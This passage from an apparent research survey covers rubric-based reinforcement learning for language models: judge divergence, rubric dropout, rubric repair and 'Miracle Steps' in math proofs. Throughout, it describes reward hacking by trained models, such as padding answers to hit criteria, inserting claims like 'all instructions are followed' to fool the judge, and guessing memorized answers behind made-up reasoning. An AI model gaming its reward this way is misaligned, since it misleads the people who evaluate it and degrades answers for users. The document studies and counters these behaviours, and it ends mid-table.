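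In all four runs, Δ correlated strongly with the outside judges' score (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judges, it was closest to zero partway through training, then leveled off or widened again. In every run, Δ was at its best within 100 steps of the outside judges' highest score. In medicine with the weak judge, stopping at that point would have lowered the outside score by at most 0.13% at any of the three model sizes. Waiting for the training judge's score to peak would have lowered it by 0.45% to 1.81%.

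Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training logs. It has access to the answers and the overall reward but not the clean score, and it looks for habits that grew between early and late answers. With the better of two underlying models, the agent found all six cases of hacking and placed the start of each inside the reference range or within six steps of it. Monitors that examined each sampled step separately missed three of the six, perhaps because a habit such as ending with a blessing doesn't look like cheating in a single answer.

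The self-internalization gap, Δ, measures how close the model has come to answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't detect when the rubric rewards the wrong things. In the medical run with the strong judge, Δ kept improving almost to the end, and the run was successful by every measure that used the rubric.

### When the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the outside judges compare this model's final answers with the original model's on 500 questions. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. The same three judges, given the same answers but no rubric, preferred the original on 78.4%. Without the rubric, they also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

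| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The fall in correctness may partly reflect the added length, because the judges scored answers by the number of false claims, giving the lowest mark for five or more. An answer nearly three times as long will do worse on that scale even if it is just as reliable sentence by sentence. In a separate count of claims, answers that met more of the presence criteria contained more false claims, so a patient reading the whole answer would still meet more errors, though the share of claims that were false was no larger.

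When GPT-5.4 rated answers without the rubric, the trained models' overall quality was lower than the originals' in all four runs. It fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and by 1.65 and 0.31 in science. The declines were much smaller with the strong judge, but even in science, where the result was best, the model trained with that judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original.

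The reversal was much milder on HealthBench's questions. Among questions with a clear majority verdict both with and without the rubric, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model on 68%, and judges who didn't have it preferred the original on 57%. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics contain more penalties than RubricHub's, but that can't explain the 57%, because neither the model in training nor the judges without a rubric saw HealthBench's criteria. A more likely reason is that the answers grew less on these questions, from about 2,100 to 3,400 characters.

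### Presence, absence and the sum

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics, and found that presence criteria carry 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. About half the total weight goes to specific statements, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy. It is fairly easy to list what a good answer should contain, but close to impossible to list every way an answer could be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

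The trained model improved on presence criteria, which carried most of the weight. It met 42.5% of them by weight, up from 27.6%, but slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% on absence criteria. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer and takes no medical knowledge to write.

This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The main evidence is a set of correlations across eight points in training. The researchers subtracted each question's average so that differences in difficulty would not distort the result. Answers that met more presence criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and made more claims (0.44), whereas absence criteria showed no relation to length. But many things change together during training. If the model had become wordy for some other reason, such as a judge that scores long answers higher, it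 would also have met more presence criteria. Separating these explanations requires changing the balance of criteria and training again, which Mahmoud and colleagues name as a next step.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, ran a test of this kind with the same model and the same medical data. When GPT-5.4 judged without a rubric, the model trained with the standard reward won only 3.1% of comparisons with the original. Increasing the weight of the absence criteria raised this to 8.5%. On HealthBench, the same change lowered the win rate slightly, from 7.1% to 6.3%.

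So the weights alone are not to blame. The broader explanation survives, because a heavier weight can't penalize an error that no criterion mentions.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to adding up the marks for individual criteria. In its experiments, Qwen3-4B was trained on RubricHub's medical questions and tested on two sets of HealthBench criteria, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. On the criteria written for each conversation, the score rose from 26.6% to 32.1%. On a separate set that reflects a consensus among physicians, it fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. One of the consensus criteria requires that a referral not be buried in text. Told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. In another answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

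Before any training, the same study tested what raises or lowers the reward by making small edits to the original model's answers to 300 cases. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, so a model can do both and still score higher. This is better evidence than a correlation because each edit changes one thing.

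Other experiments in the study rule out some simpler explanations. Answers that were 42% shorter scored 27.1% on the physicians' criteria, hardly better than 26.0%, so length alone is not the problem. Changing only how the judge combined the criteria, while keeping their wording the same, raised the score to between 35% and 37%, still far below the untrained model. The two explanations are compatible, because a list made up mostly of presence criteria offers many easy marks, and a sum lets those marks make up for a missing decision.

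The training data did not cause the problem either. A copy of the model trained to imitate RubricHub's sample answers, with no rubric reward, scored 66.3% on the physicians' criteria. It also beat the rubric-trained model on HealthBench's ordinary criteria, by 35.1% to 31.9%. Li, Zhao and colleagues found the opposite when they compared imitation with rubric rewards. But imitation lowered the model's score on GPQA-Diamond by 5.1 points, while rubric rewards had raised it by 3.6.

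### How far to trust the outside judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained one model in each setting, so their margins of error account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* partly addresses this gap, since the medical decline appeared in all three of its training runs and at two model sizes.

A deeper limit is that the outside judges are language models too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with human experts on about 3,200 criterion judgments in each subject, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that averages how well a grader recognizes passes and how well it recognizes fails. The outside judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3, roughly the level of agreement among human graders. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong training judge scored just over 80 in both, within the outside judges' range.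 Some of the 15–21% of new credits that the outside judges rejected in medicine may therefore reflect disagreement between about equally accurate judges. The experts also marked answers by older GPT-4 models, not by models that had learned to exploit a judge's weaknesses over hundreds of training steps.

Even without a rubric, the judges had a prompt instructing them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. That is sensible advice for medicine, but it favors the original model. Ryu and colleagues found that one of their models, trained with a modified reward, beat the original in 14.3% of comparisons under this prompt and in 65.2% under a different one. They did not report how the standard rubric-trained model does under the second prompt, so it isn't clear how much of the reversal depends on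 the prompt's wording.

The choice of judge can matter even more. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric compared trained and untrained models in four fields. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%, so the two judges reached opposite conclusions. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. The preference for the untrained model is therefore well supported in medicine, uncertain in science, and absent in writing.

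In other projects, clinicians compared whole answers and preferred the trained models. *CLR-voyance* (2026) reports that clinicians who didn't know which model was which preferred a rubric-trained model for hospital decisions to Qwen3-8B, the model it started from. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), clinicians preferred a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash trained in simulated consultations in 87.6% of 97 cases, and its rubric scores had also risen. These projects used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict the medical results above, but they show that training can raise a model's rubric scores and also produce answers doctors prefer. The experts in Mahmoud and colleagues' study marked individual criteria and never compared the two models' answers, so we don't know whether doctors would also prefer the original.

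## Changing the rubric to stop the gaming

Several research groups have tried changing the rubric to stop models from exploiting lenient judges and incomplete rubrics, because a fixed list of criteria gives the model a fixed target. The simplest method comes from *Rubric Dropout*, which a team at Scale AI and several universities published in August 2026. At each training step, the method leaves a random 30% or 50% of a question's criteria out of the reward, but always keeps at least three. The reward is the usual weighted share of the remaining criteria that the answer meets.

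The name "dropout" comes from a neural network technique in which developers switch off random units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Suppose a model has learned to open every answer with a bulleted summary, which earns the mark for "well-organized" whatever the content. The habit earns that mark at every step under a fixed rubric, but only about half the time with 50% dropout. The training judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

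### One draw for the whole group

All the answers to a question must be graded on the same criteria, because GRPO reinforces an answer for scoring higher than the others in its group. Take a rubric with six equally weighted criteria and two identical answers that meet only the first three. If the first answer were graded on only those three criteria and the second on only the other three, they would score 1 and 0. Training would then make one answer more likely and the other less likely, although they are identical. Grading both on the same draw of criteria always gives them the same score. The researchers make a new draw for each question at each step.

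On average, dropout doesn't change what the reward favors. If each criterion drops out with probability f, an answer's expected lead over its group shrinks by a factor of 1 − f, and GRPO's rescaling cancels that. Dropout does add noise. The variance of the lead is

f(1 − f) × [(w₁d₁)² + (w₂d₂)² + … + (wₖdₖ)²]

where w is a criterion's weight and d is how far the answer's result on it exceeds the group's average. Suppose two answers both lead by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth a point each. At f = 0.5, the variance is 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The first answer's lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 seven times out of eight.

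Noisy rewards slow learning, so dropout should slow general improvement less than it slows the learning of tricks that exploit a single criterion. The researchers offer this as a motivation for the method, not as an established mechanism. By the same calculation, such a trick still raises the reward on average, so a model that trains for long enough may still learn it.

### Scores with and without dropout

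The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, an outside judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations or 368 ResearchQA questions, using rubrics not used in training.

Without dropout, the 8B medical model's score from the outside judge peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 points to 44. A stricter outside judge would explain a constant gap, but not scores moving in opposite directions. In science, the outside score fell further, from 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. By then every answer reached the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists.

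The table gives the outside judge's scores in percent. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Subject | Model | Peak, no dropout | Peak, 30% | Peak, 50% | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% | Late, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8B | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| | 4B | 27.9 | 28.0 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| | 1.7B | 19.8 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
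| Science | 8B | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| | 4B | 63.2 | 62.6 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| | 1.7B | 50.3 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late score in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. The largest gain was 7.0 points, for the 8B science model. Much of that gain came from criteria that require real content. At step 600, the model met 55.9% of the criteria about comparisons when trained with 50% dropout and 41.9% when trained without it.

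The medical gains are less secure. The team repeated only one of the dropout runs in the table, for the 4B medical model at 50%. The late score was 26.2% in the first run and 23.1% in the second, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so the gain disappeared. None of the medical gains is larger than the 3.1-point difference between those two runs. The evidence for the recommended range of 30% to 50% is weak for the same reason, since the 8B medical model's late score varied only between 27.7% and 30.1% across five dropout rates from 20% to 60%.

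Dropout also left most of the gaming in place. Late in training, GPT-4o-mini still gave the 8B medical model 97.6% of the marks on the full training rubric, compared with 98.0% without dropout. On the HealthBench conversations, dropout lowered the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the outside judge rejected only from 40.4% to 37.2%. In science, it lowered the share more, from 37.3% to 29.5%.

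### Dropout or stopping early

A developer could also stop training when the outside score peaks. In every row of the table, the peak without dropout is higher than either late score with dropout. For the 8B science model, the difference is 10.1 points. That model peaked near step 200, so stopping there would also have cut training by two thirds. With 50% dropout, its score still fell 16.4 points from the peak by step 600.

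Each peak is the best of about 30 measurements, so it is slightly inflated, but not by 10 points. The difference between the peaks with and without dropout measures what dropout adds to stopping training at the right time. In medicine, that difference was less than a point at all three model sizes. In science, the better of the two dropout rates raised the peak by 2.3 points at 8B, 0.2 at 4B and 3.3 at 1.7B.

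The outside judge's score can signal when to stop training, unlike the training judge's score, which keeps rising. The outside judge costs 20 times as much per token, but using it may still be affordable. For RubricHub's 29,418 science questions, covering the set about 1.3 times in 600 steps means about 64 questions and 1,000 answers per step. If the outside judge grades 368 test answers every 20 steps, it grades less than 2% as many answers as the training judge. At similar lengths, this would add about a third to the judging bill. The self-internalization gap that Mahmoud and colleagues proposed is another possible signal, and it needs no outside judge.

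Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't check often or who has to keep training past the peak. For example, a model that trains on many subjects at once may peak at a different time in each, and the developer can choose only one stopping point.

The researchers tested whether dropout only slows everything down. They compared 8B runs at points where the training judge gave the same share of undeserved credit. In medicine, with that share at 40%, the model scored 31.3% with dropout and 28.5% without. In science, at 35%, the scores were 52.5% and 50.8%. When they extended the runs to two passes through the data, the dropout models stayed ahead. These results suggest that dropout gives a better trade-off and not just a delay, though they come from one run per condition.

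Early stopping can fail too, because it works only if the signal falls when the answers get worse. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a strong judge, the rubric-based measures gave no reason to stop, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers.

### Dropping similar criteria together

Many rubrics have several criteria that reward the same thing. One medical question in RubricHub is about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. Three of its 16 criteria reward saying that the injury becomes rare after about age 5. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability 0.5, at least one of these three remains seven times in eight, so the same statement is usually still rewarded.

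Block Dropout groups such criteria into blocks and drops or keeps each block as a unit, so all three disappear half the time. The researchers build the blocks once, before training. A language model converts each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers link any two whose cosine similarity (a standard measure of closeness) is at least 0.62. Linked criteria form a block, unless the block would take up too much of the rubric.

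Block Dropout beat independent dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is doubtful because it comes from only the second 4B medical run of each method, where Block Dropout scored 25.9% and independent dropout 23.1%. In the first runs, independent dropout led, 26.2% to 25.1%. Averaged over both runs, Block Dropout leads by less than a point.

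Dropping criteria in blocks also removes more of the reward signal. In a sample of science answers, leaving out half the criteria independently removed only about 20% of the variation in reward, because the remaining criteria gave similar marks. The researchers estimate that blocks remove about 30%. Part of the gain could therefore come from stronger dropout. But raising the dropout rate alone does not produce the same gain, since independent dropout at 60% scored slightly below no dropout in medicine.

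### Four ways to change the criteria

Dropout doesn't fix bad criteria. In the nursemaid's elbow rubric, one criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires each of two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice. The model still earns marks for repeating these phrases whenever those criteria aren't dropped.

Other researchers have changed the rubric's criteria. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) added criteria against known tricks. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) and *DR Tulu* wrote new criteria throughout training. Two other papers improved the rubrics before training began. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focused on distinguishing excellent answers from good ones, and *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked each rubric to find its weak points.

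| Method | Failure it addresses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for tricks (*AdvancedIF*) | A judge that believes an answer's praise of itself | Two more criteria per question |
| Online elicitation | Missing criteria, including ones that become relevant as the model changes | Eight comparisons by a second model per question at each step, and about eight more criteria to grade |
| *DR Tulu* | Missing criteria and newly discovered tricks | Web searches beforehand and new criteria for each question at each step |
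| *Chasing the Tail* | Missing criteria that would separate the best answers | Answers from stronger models and a few rewrites, once per question |
| *Rubric Armor* | Missing and vague criteria | Up to seven rounds of attack and repair, once per question |

### Penalties for known tricks

While He et al. were training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The training judge accepted these remarks as evidence that the instructions had been followed. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean answer without oddities such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other requires a complete last sentence.

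They report that this fully solved the problem, but their evidence is a qualitative comparison. In their example, a teacher asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. Without the two criteria, the model follows each joke with a note on which requirements it meets, then revises a joke and repeats the whole set until the text breaks off. With them, it writes five jokes and stops. The complete training method raised the model's score on their own test from 51.4% to 58.1%, but they give no figure for the effect of the two criteria alone.

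The penalties are severe because an answer earns 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. One boastful sentence therefore reduces the score to 0, whereas under a weighted sum other merits could make up for it. All-or-nothing scoring also gave better results than rewarding the share of criteria met, by 58.1% to 53.6%, although the test also counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion. On a hard question, however, all the answers may score 0, and the model then learns nothing from them under GRPO.

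He and colleagues also trained the judge on human experts' decisions, which raised its agreement with experts from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. This took far more human work than adding the two criteria, but it may protect against mistakes that nobody has listed.

These penalties differ from the pitfalls that lowered HealthBench scores in RubricHub, where a model had to guess the likely mistakes for each question. Here the researchers had already seen the trick, and the same two criteria fit every question. The weakness is that somebody has to notice each new trick before adding a penalty for it.

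### Writing new criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues give an example of what a fixed rubric misses. A question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid still gets full marks, while one that usefully points out that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets nothing extra.

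At each training step, Rezaei and colleagues pair eight answers from the current model with eight from a control, which is either the starting model or the model just before the latest update. OpenAI's o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria. About eight remain after duplicates are removed, and the researchers add these to the rubric used for that step's reward. They proved that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding criteria lowers that limit only if those criteria really matter.

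The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and human-written rubrics. On AlpacaEval, where a judge without a rubric compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the win rate was 46.4% with the fixed rubrics and 55.0% with the growing ones. Adding a fixed set of general requirements instead gave 44.4%. Drawing new criteria from single answers rather than pairs gave 48.1%, so comparing two answers seems to help.

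These gains are much smaller after adjusting for length. The length-controlled win rate was 28.2% before training, 28.0% with fixed rubrics and 30.4% with growing ones. Fixed rubrics therefore produced no measurable improvement beyond longer answers, and the new criteria added about two points. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%, a difference of about four of the 198 questions. Rezaei and colleagues did not track a training judge against an outside judge, so their results provide little direct evidence about gaming.

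*DR Tulu* uses a model to write new criteria, both positive and negative, from several answers at once and the results of their web searches. For example, a negative criterion could penalize the model in training when it started copying retrieved text word for word to improve its citation score. To keep the list short, *DR Tulu* deletes any new criterion on which all the answers get the same mark and keeps those with the widest spread of marks. Training without the new criteria lowered scores by up to 2 points on average, and the gap widened as training went on.

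Focusing on the criteria that some answers meet and others miss is risky, because the model may be learning to exploit those criteria. *Rubric Dropout* tested the related method by Tyagi and colleagues, which gives such criteria more weight. Late in training, the 8B medical model scored 27.0% with this method and 28.2% with ordinary training. That difference is well within the variation between runs, and the tested version left out some of the original's smoothing.

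A changing rubric also makes the training score harder to interpret, since the same score can be based on different criteria at different times. *DR Tulu* reports that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean a better result on its tests.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang and colleagues argue that reward errors on the best answers do the most damage. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward. A small β lets training move the model further from where it started. High-reward answers soon dominate, so the ranking of the rest hardly matters.

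Suppose r is an answer's percentile among the starting model's answers, and β is 0.1. With a correct reward, the trained model's average answer is at the 90th percentile. If the reward reverses the order of the bottom half, the average stays almost exactly there. If it reverses the order of the top half, the average falls to about the 60th percentile.

Zhang and colleagues revise rubrics to better distinguish between strong answers. They collect strong answers, score them with the current rubric, and give the best two to GPT-4.1, which looks for what distinguishes them and revises the rubric. The process can then repeat. In one case, both answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, among other changes. One answer then scored 25 out of 27 and the other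 22.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with five kinds of rubric. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model's medical answers to those of the official Qwen3-8B.

| Answers used to revise the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| One pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| One pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 31.6% |
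| Four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Four pairs from 16 strong models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The win rates are biased toward this method because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both tasks so that disagreements between two models would not affect the comparison. The HealthBench scores, which are based on physicians' criteria, also show a gain, but a smaller one.

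Even after revision, the rubrics were imperfect at comparing strong answers, where accuracy matters most. On pairs of such answers, the rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time before revision and 47.9% after the last kind of revision, with ties counted as wrong. In longer training runs, models trained on the unrevised rubrics peaked early and declined quickly. Models trained on the most refined rubrics took much longer to decline, but they eventually did, so a developer would still need to know when to stop training.

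### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang and colleagues have a model write answers designed to cheat, whereas all the comparisons so far used answers that models had written in good faith or during training. One rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

In each round, an attacker model tries to write an answer that passes every criterion but fails the task, and describes what is wrong with it. A second model, which can't see the rubric, checks that the flaw is real and serious. A third revises the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the bad answer loses marks under it and a reviewer finds that it keeps the other valid criteria. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without a change.

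Yang and colleagues first tested how accurately the rubrics identified the better answer in pairs where one was known to be better. Accuracy was 70.1% for rubrics taken directly from a model, 74.0% for rubrics made with the *Chasing the Tail* method, and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. When the attacker described possible flaws but didn't write a flawed answer, accuracy was 71.7%. The repairs improved accuracy while adding few criteria. On one of the test sets, the average rubric grew from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

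They then trained three small models on 2,000 ordinary user questions. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 11.9 points with repaired rubrics and 12.3 points with the *Chasing the Tail* method. After adjusting for answer length, the gains were 4.7 and 3.0 points. Longer answers again account for most of the apparent improvement, though for a somewhat smaller share of it with repaired rubrics.

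The same model also improved on difficult HealthBench conversations, although its training had not focused on medicine. Its average score over five qualities rose from 28.9% to 32.2%, compared with 29.6% after training on unrepaired rubrics. Its communication quality score rose from 52.7% to 56.3%, while training on the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics lowered it to 51.2%.

Yang and colleagues describe this as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They didn't track the training judge's score and an outside judge's score during training, which would have shown whether the two still drift apart. The attack also finds only flaws that one language model can generate and another can detect. By default, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite filled every role except the grader's, so any flaw it doesn't detect would stay in the rubric, and the model in training could still exploit it.

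## Olympiad proofs marked with a marking scheme

When outside judges disagree about a medical answer, it is hard to tell whether training improved it. Mathematical proofs are easier to judge because a proof either works or has a gap, and expert markers usually agree which. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, markers score each of a contestant's six solutions from 0 to 7. They follow a marking scheme, a rubric that divides the seven marks among the stages of a proof.

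Many contest problems also have a final answer, and the training reward that is easiest to compute checks only that. But reinforcement learning makes everything in a rewarded solution more likely, including its bad steps. A correct guess with a made-up justification gets the same reward as a sound derivation, so if guessing succeeds more often than derivation on hard problems, training favors guessing. The iGSM experiments found that even models trained only on valid derivations produce bad steps, which this reward can then reinforce.

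### Answers that come from nowhere

Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 competition problems, rewarding only the final answer, and then read its solutions. One problem is to find all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a complicated equation. The model tries two pairs that fail. It then gives the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without a reason, checks the equation only for n = 1, and writes that there are no others. Yuan and colleagues call such an unexplained jump to the correct answer a Miracle Step.

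They collected four solutions to each of 170 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew up a first list of flaws in solutions with correct answers, and four human annotators checked and refined it. The final list has six types:

| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
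| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after several confused steps | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are minor. A human marker might take off one mark for a missing check that x is not 0, whereas a Miracle Step leaves out the derivation altogether.

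To find out where the answers came from, Yuan and colleagues had the model give a final answer with no working and collected its 64 most likely candidates. Across four test sets, the correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems. In one set, AIME 2024, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 blind guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The correct answer was among the model's candidates for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of problems with the other flaws.

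The most likely explanation is that the model saw many of these problems and their answers before this training began. Yuan and colleagues call the link to memorization a correlation, since a model might also narrow down an answer through calculation that it doesn't write out. Repeating the test on problems published after the model's training data ends would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the model can reach the answer without relying on its written solution, and rewarding the final answer encourages this.

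Larger models made the same kinds of mistake in 2025. Annotators checked their solutions to 32 problems, chosen because the small model had reached correct answers to them only through unsound reasoning. They found unsound reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25, though o4-mini's solutions were very terse and so harder to judge.

### Rewarding the whole solution

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is the Rubric Reward Model. They had Gemini write a 10-point rubric for each training problem, aimed at the six flaws, and instructed it not to tie any criterion to a particular method. Gemini also scored sample solutions against these rubrics, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce its scores. This reward model takes the problem, the rubric and the entire solution as input and outputs a score from 0 to 10, which replaces the final-answer reward.

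The first two rows of the table cover AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems. Gemini classified the reasoning as sound or unsound. The other rows count flawed solutions with correct answers.

| Measure | Final-answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a correct answer in any attempt | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Problems with a correct answer and sound reasoning in any attempt | 26.7% | 62.6% |
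| Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

Few users would ask for 1,024 attempts, but the rubric-trained model was also ahead at every smaller number.

The increase in the last row is less worrying than it looks. One problem involves reflecting and shifting a point six times, and two rounds of the process always return the point to its starting place. The model trained on final answers missed this and miscounted the rounds, but still reached the correct point. The rubric-trained model found the pattern and used it correctly, then made a mistake in an unnecessary check at the end. Both solutions count as flawed, although only the rubric-trained model actually derived its answer.

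A human check suggests that the rubric-trained model did not adapt to Gemini's preferences, even though Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and checked the test solutions. Gemini wrongly accepted 8 of 152 unsound solutions from the model trained on final answers, but only 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained model. The flaw counts are less reliable, because they leave out solutions that Gemini gave full marks. A Miracle Step that Gemini missed would therefore not be among the 50. Such cases are probably not rare, since 17.6% of the solutions that the reward model gave 10 out of 10 were unsound.

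### What a judge needs to see

Problems that ask only for a proof have no final answer to check, so the mark depends entirely on the judge. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a dataset for measuring how well language models mark proofs. It has 145 problems from six contests held between 2022 and 2025, and 435 proofs written by three language models. Three experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. For 41% of the proofs, two of them gave marks independently, and these were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions.

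Ma and colleagues then had language models mark the same proofs, and varied the information they gave the models. The table gives the average distance between a model's mark and the experts' mark.

| Judge | Problem only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
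| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference solution did. When the judges had only the problem, they scored proofs too high, especially bad ones. o3 gave one proof full marks this way, then 1 out of 7 when it also had the scheme and the solution.

Adding the reference solution to the scheme helped only o3. Every judge gave higher marks on average when it had the solution, which may explain the result. With the scheme alone, o3 had marked 0.38 too low, so the increase corrected its error, while the other judges became too generous. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, saw a similar effect when choosing a training judge. Adding the reference solution raised gpt-oss-20B's error from 1.19 to 1.26, so they left it out. These differences are small, and many of those reported by Ma and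 colleagues are within the margin of error.

The scheme's advantage is partly circular, because the experts had used the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution with a new scheme instead, its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote the scheme. Both new schemes still reduced the error compared with the reference solution alone, but by less than half as much as the original scheme did.

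The best judge in the study, ProofGrader, takes the median of five marks from o3, which is given both the marking scheme and the solution. Its error was 0.93. ProofGrader was also used to pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and human experts gave its picks an average of 4.14 marks. The average was 2.48 for a judge that only labelled proofs "correct" or "incorrect", and perfect choices would have averaged 4.62.

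That is encouraging, but Ma and colleagues didn't train a model on ProofGrader's marks. ProofGrader sometimes gave high marks to proofs laid out like the marking scheme even when the central claim was false, which would be a problem in training. Judges in medicine similarly credited answers that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim.

### A correct proof by another route

A scheme can also be too strict. Suppose the problem is to prove that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every positive integer n, which is far easier than any IMO problem. The reference solution factors the expression into (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive integers, so at least one factor is even and one is a multiple of 3. The first two columns of the table show a scheme that someone might write from this solution.

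Suppose a model writes two proofs. The first factors the expression and shows that one factor is even, but it checks that one factor is a multiple of 3 only for n up to 5 and then assumes that this always holds. The second uses the fact that (n − 1)n(n + 1)/6 is the number of ways to choose 3 objects from n + 1, which must be a whole number. The second proof is complete, although it contains nothing about even numbers or multiples of 3.

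| Checkpoint | Marks | First proof | Second proof, marked literally | Second proof, marked by purpose |
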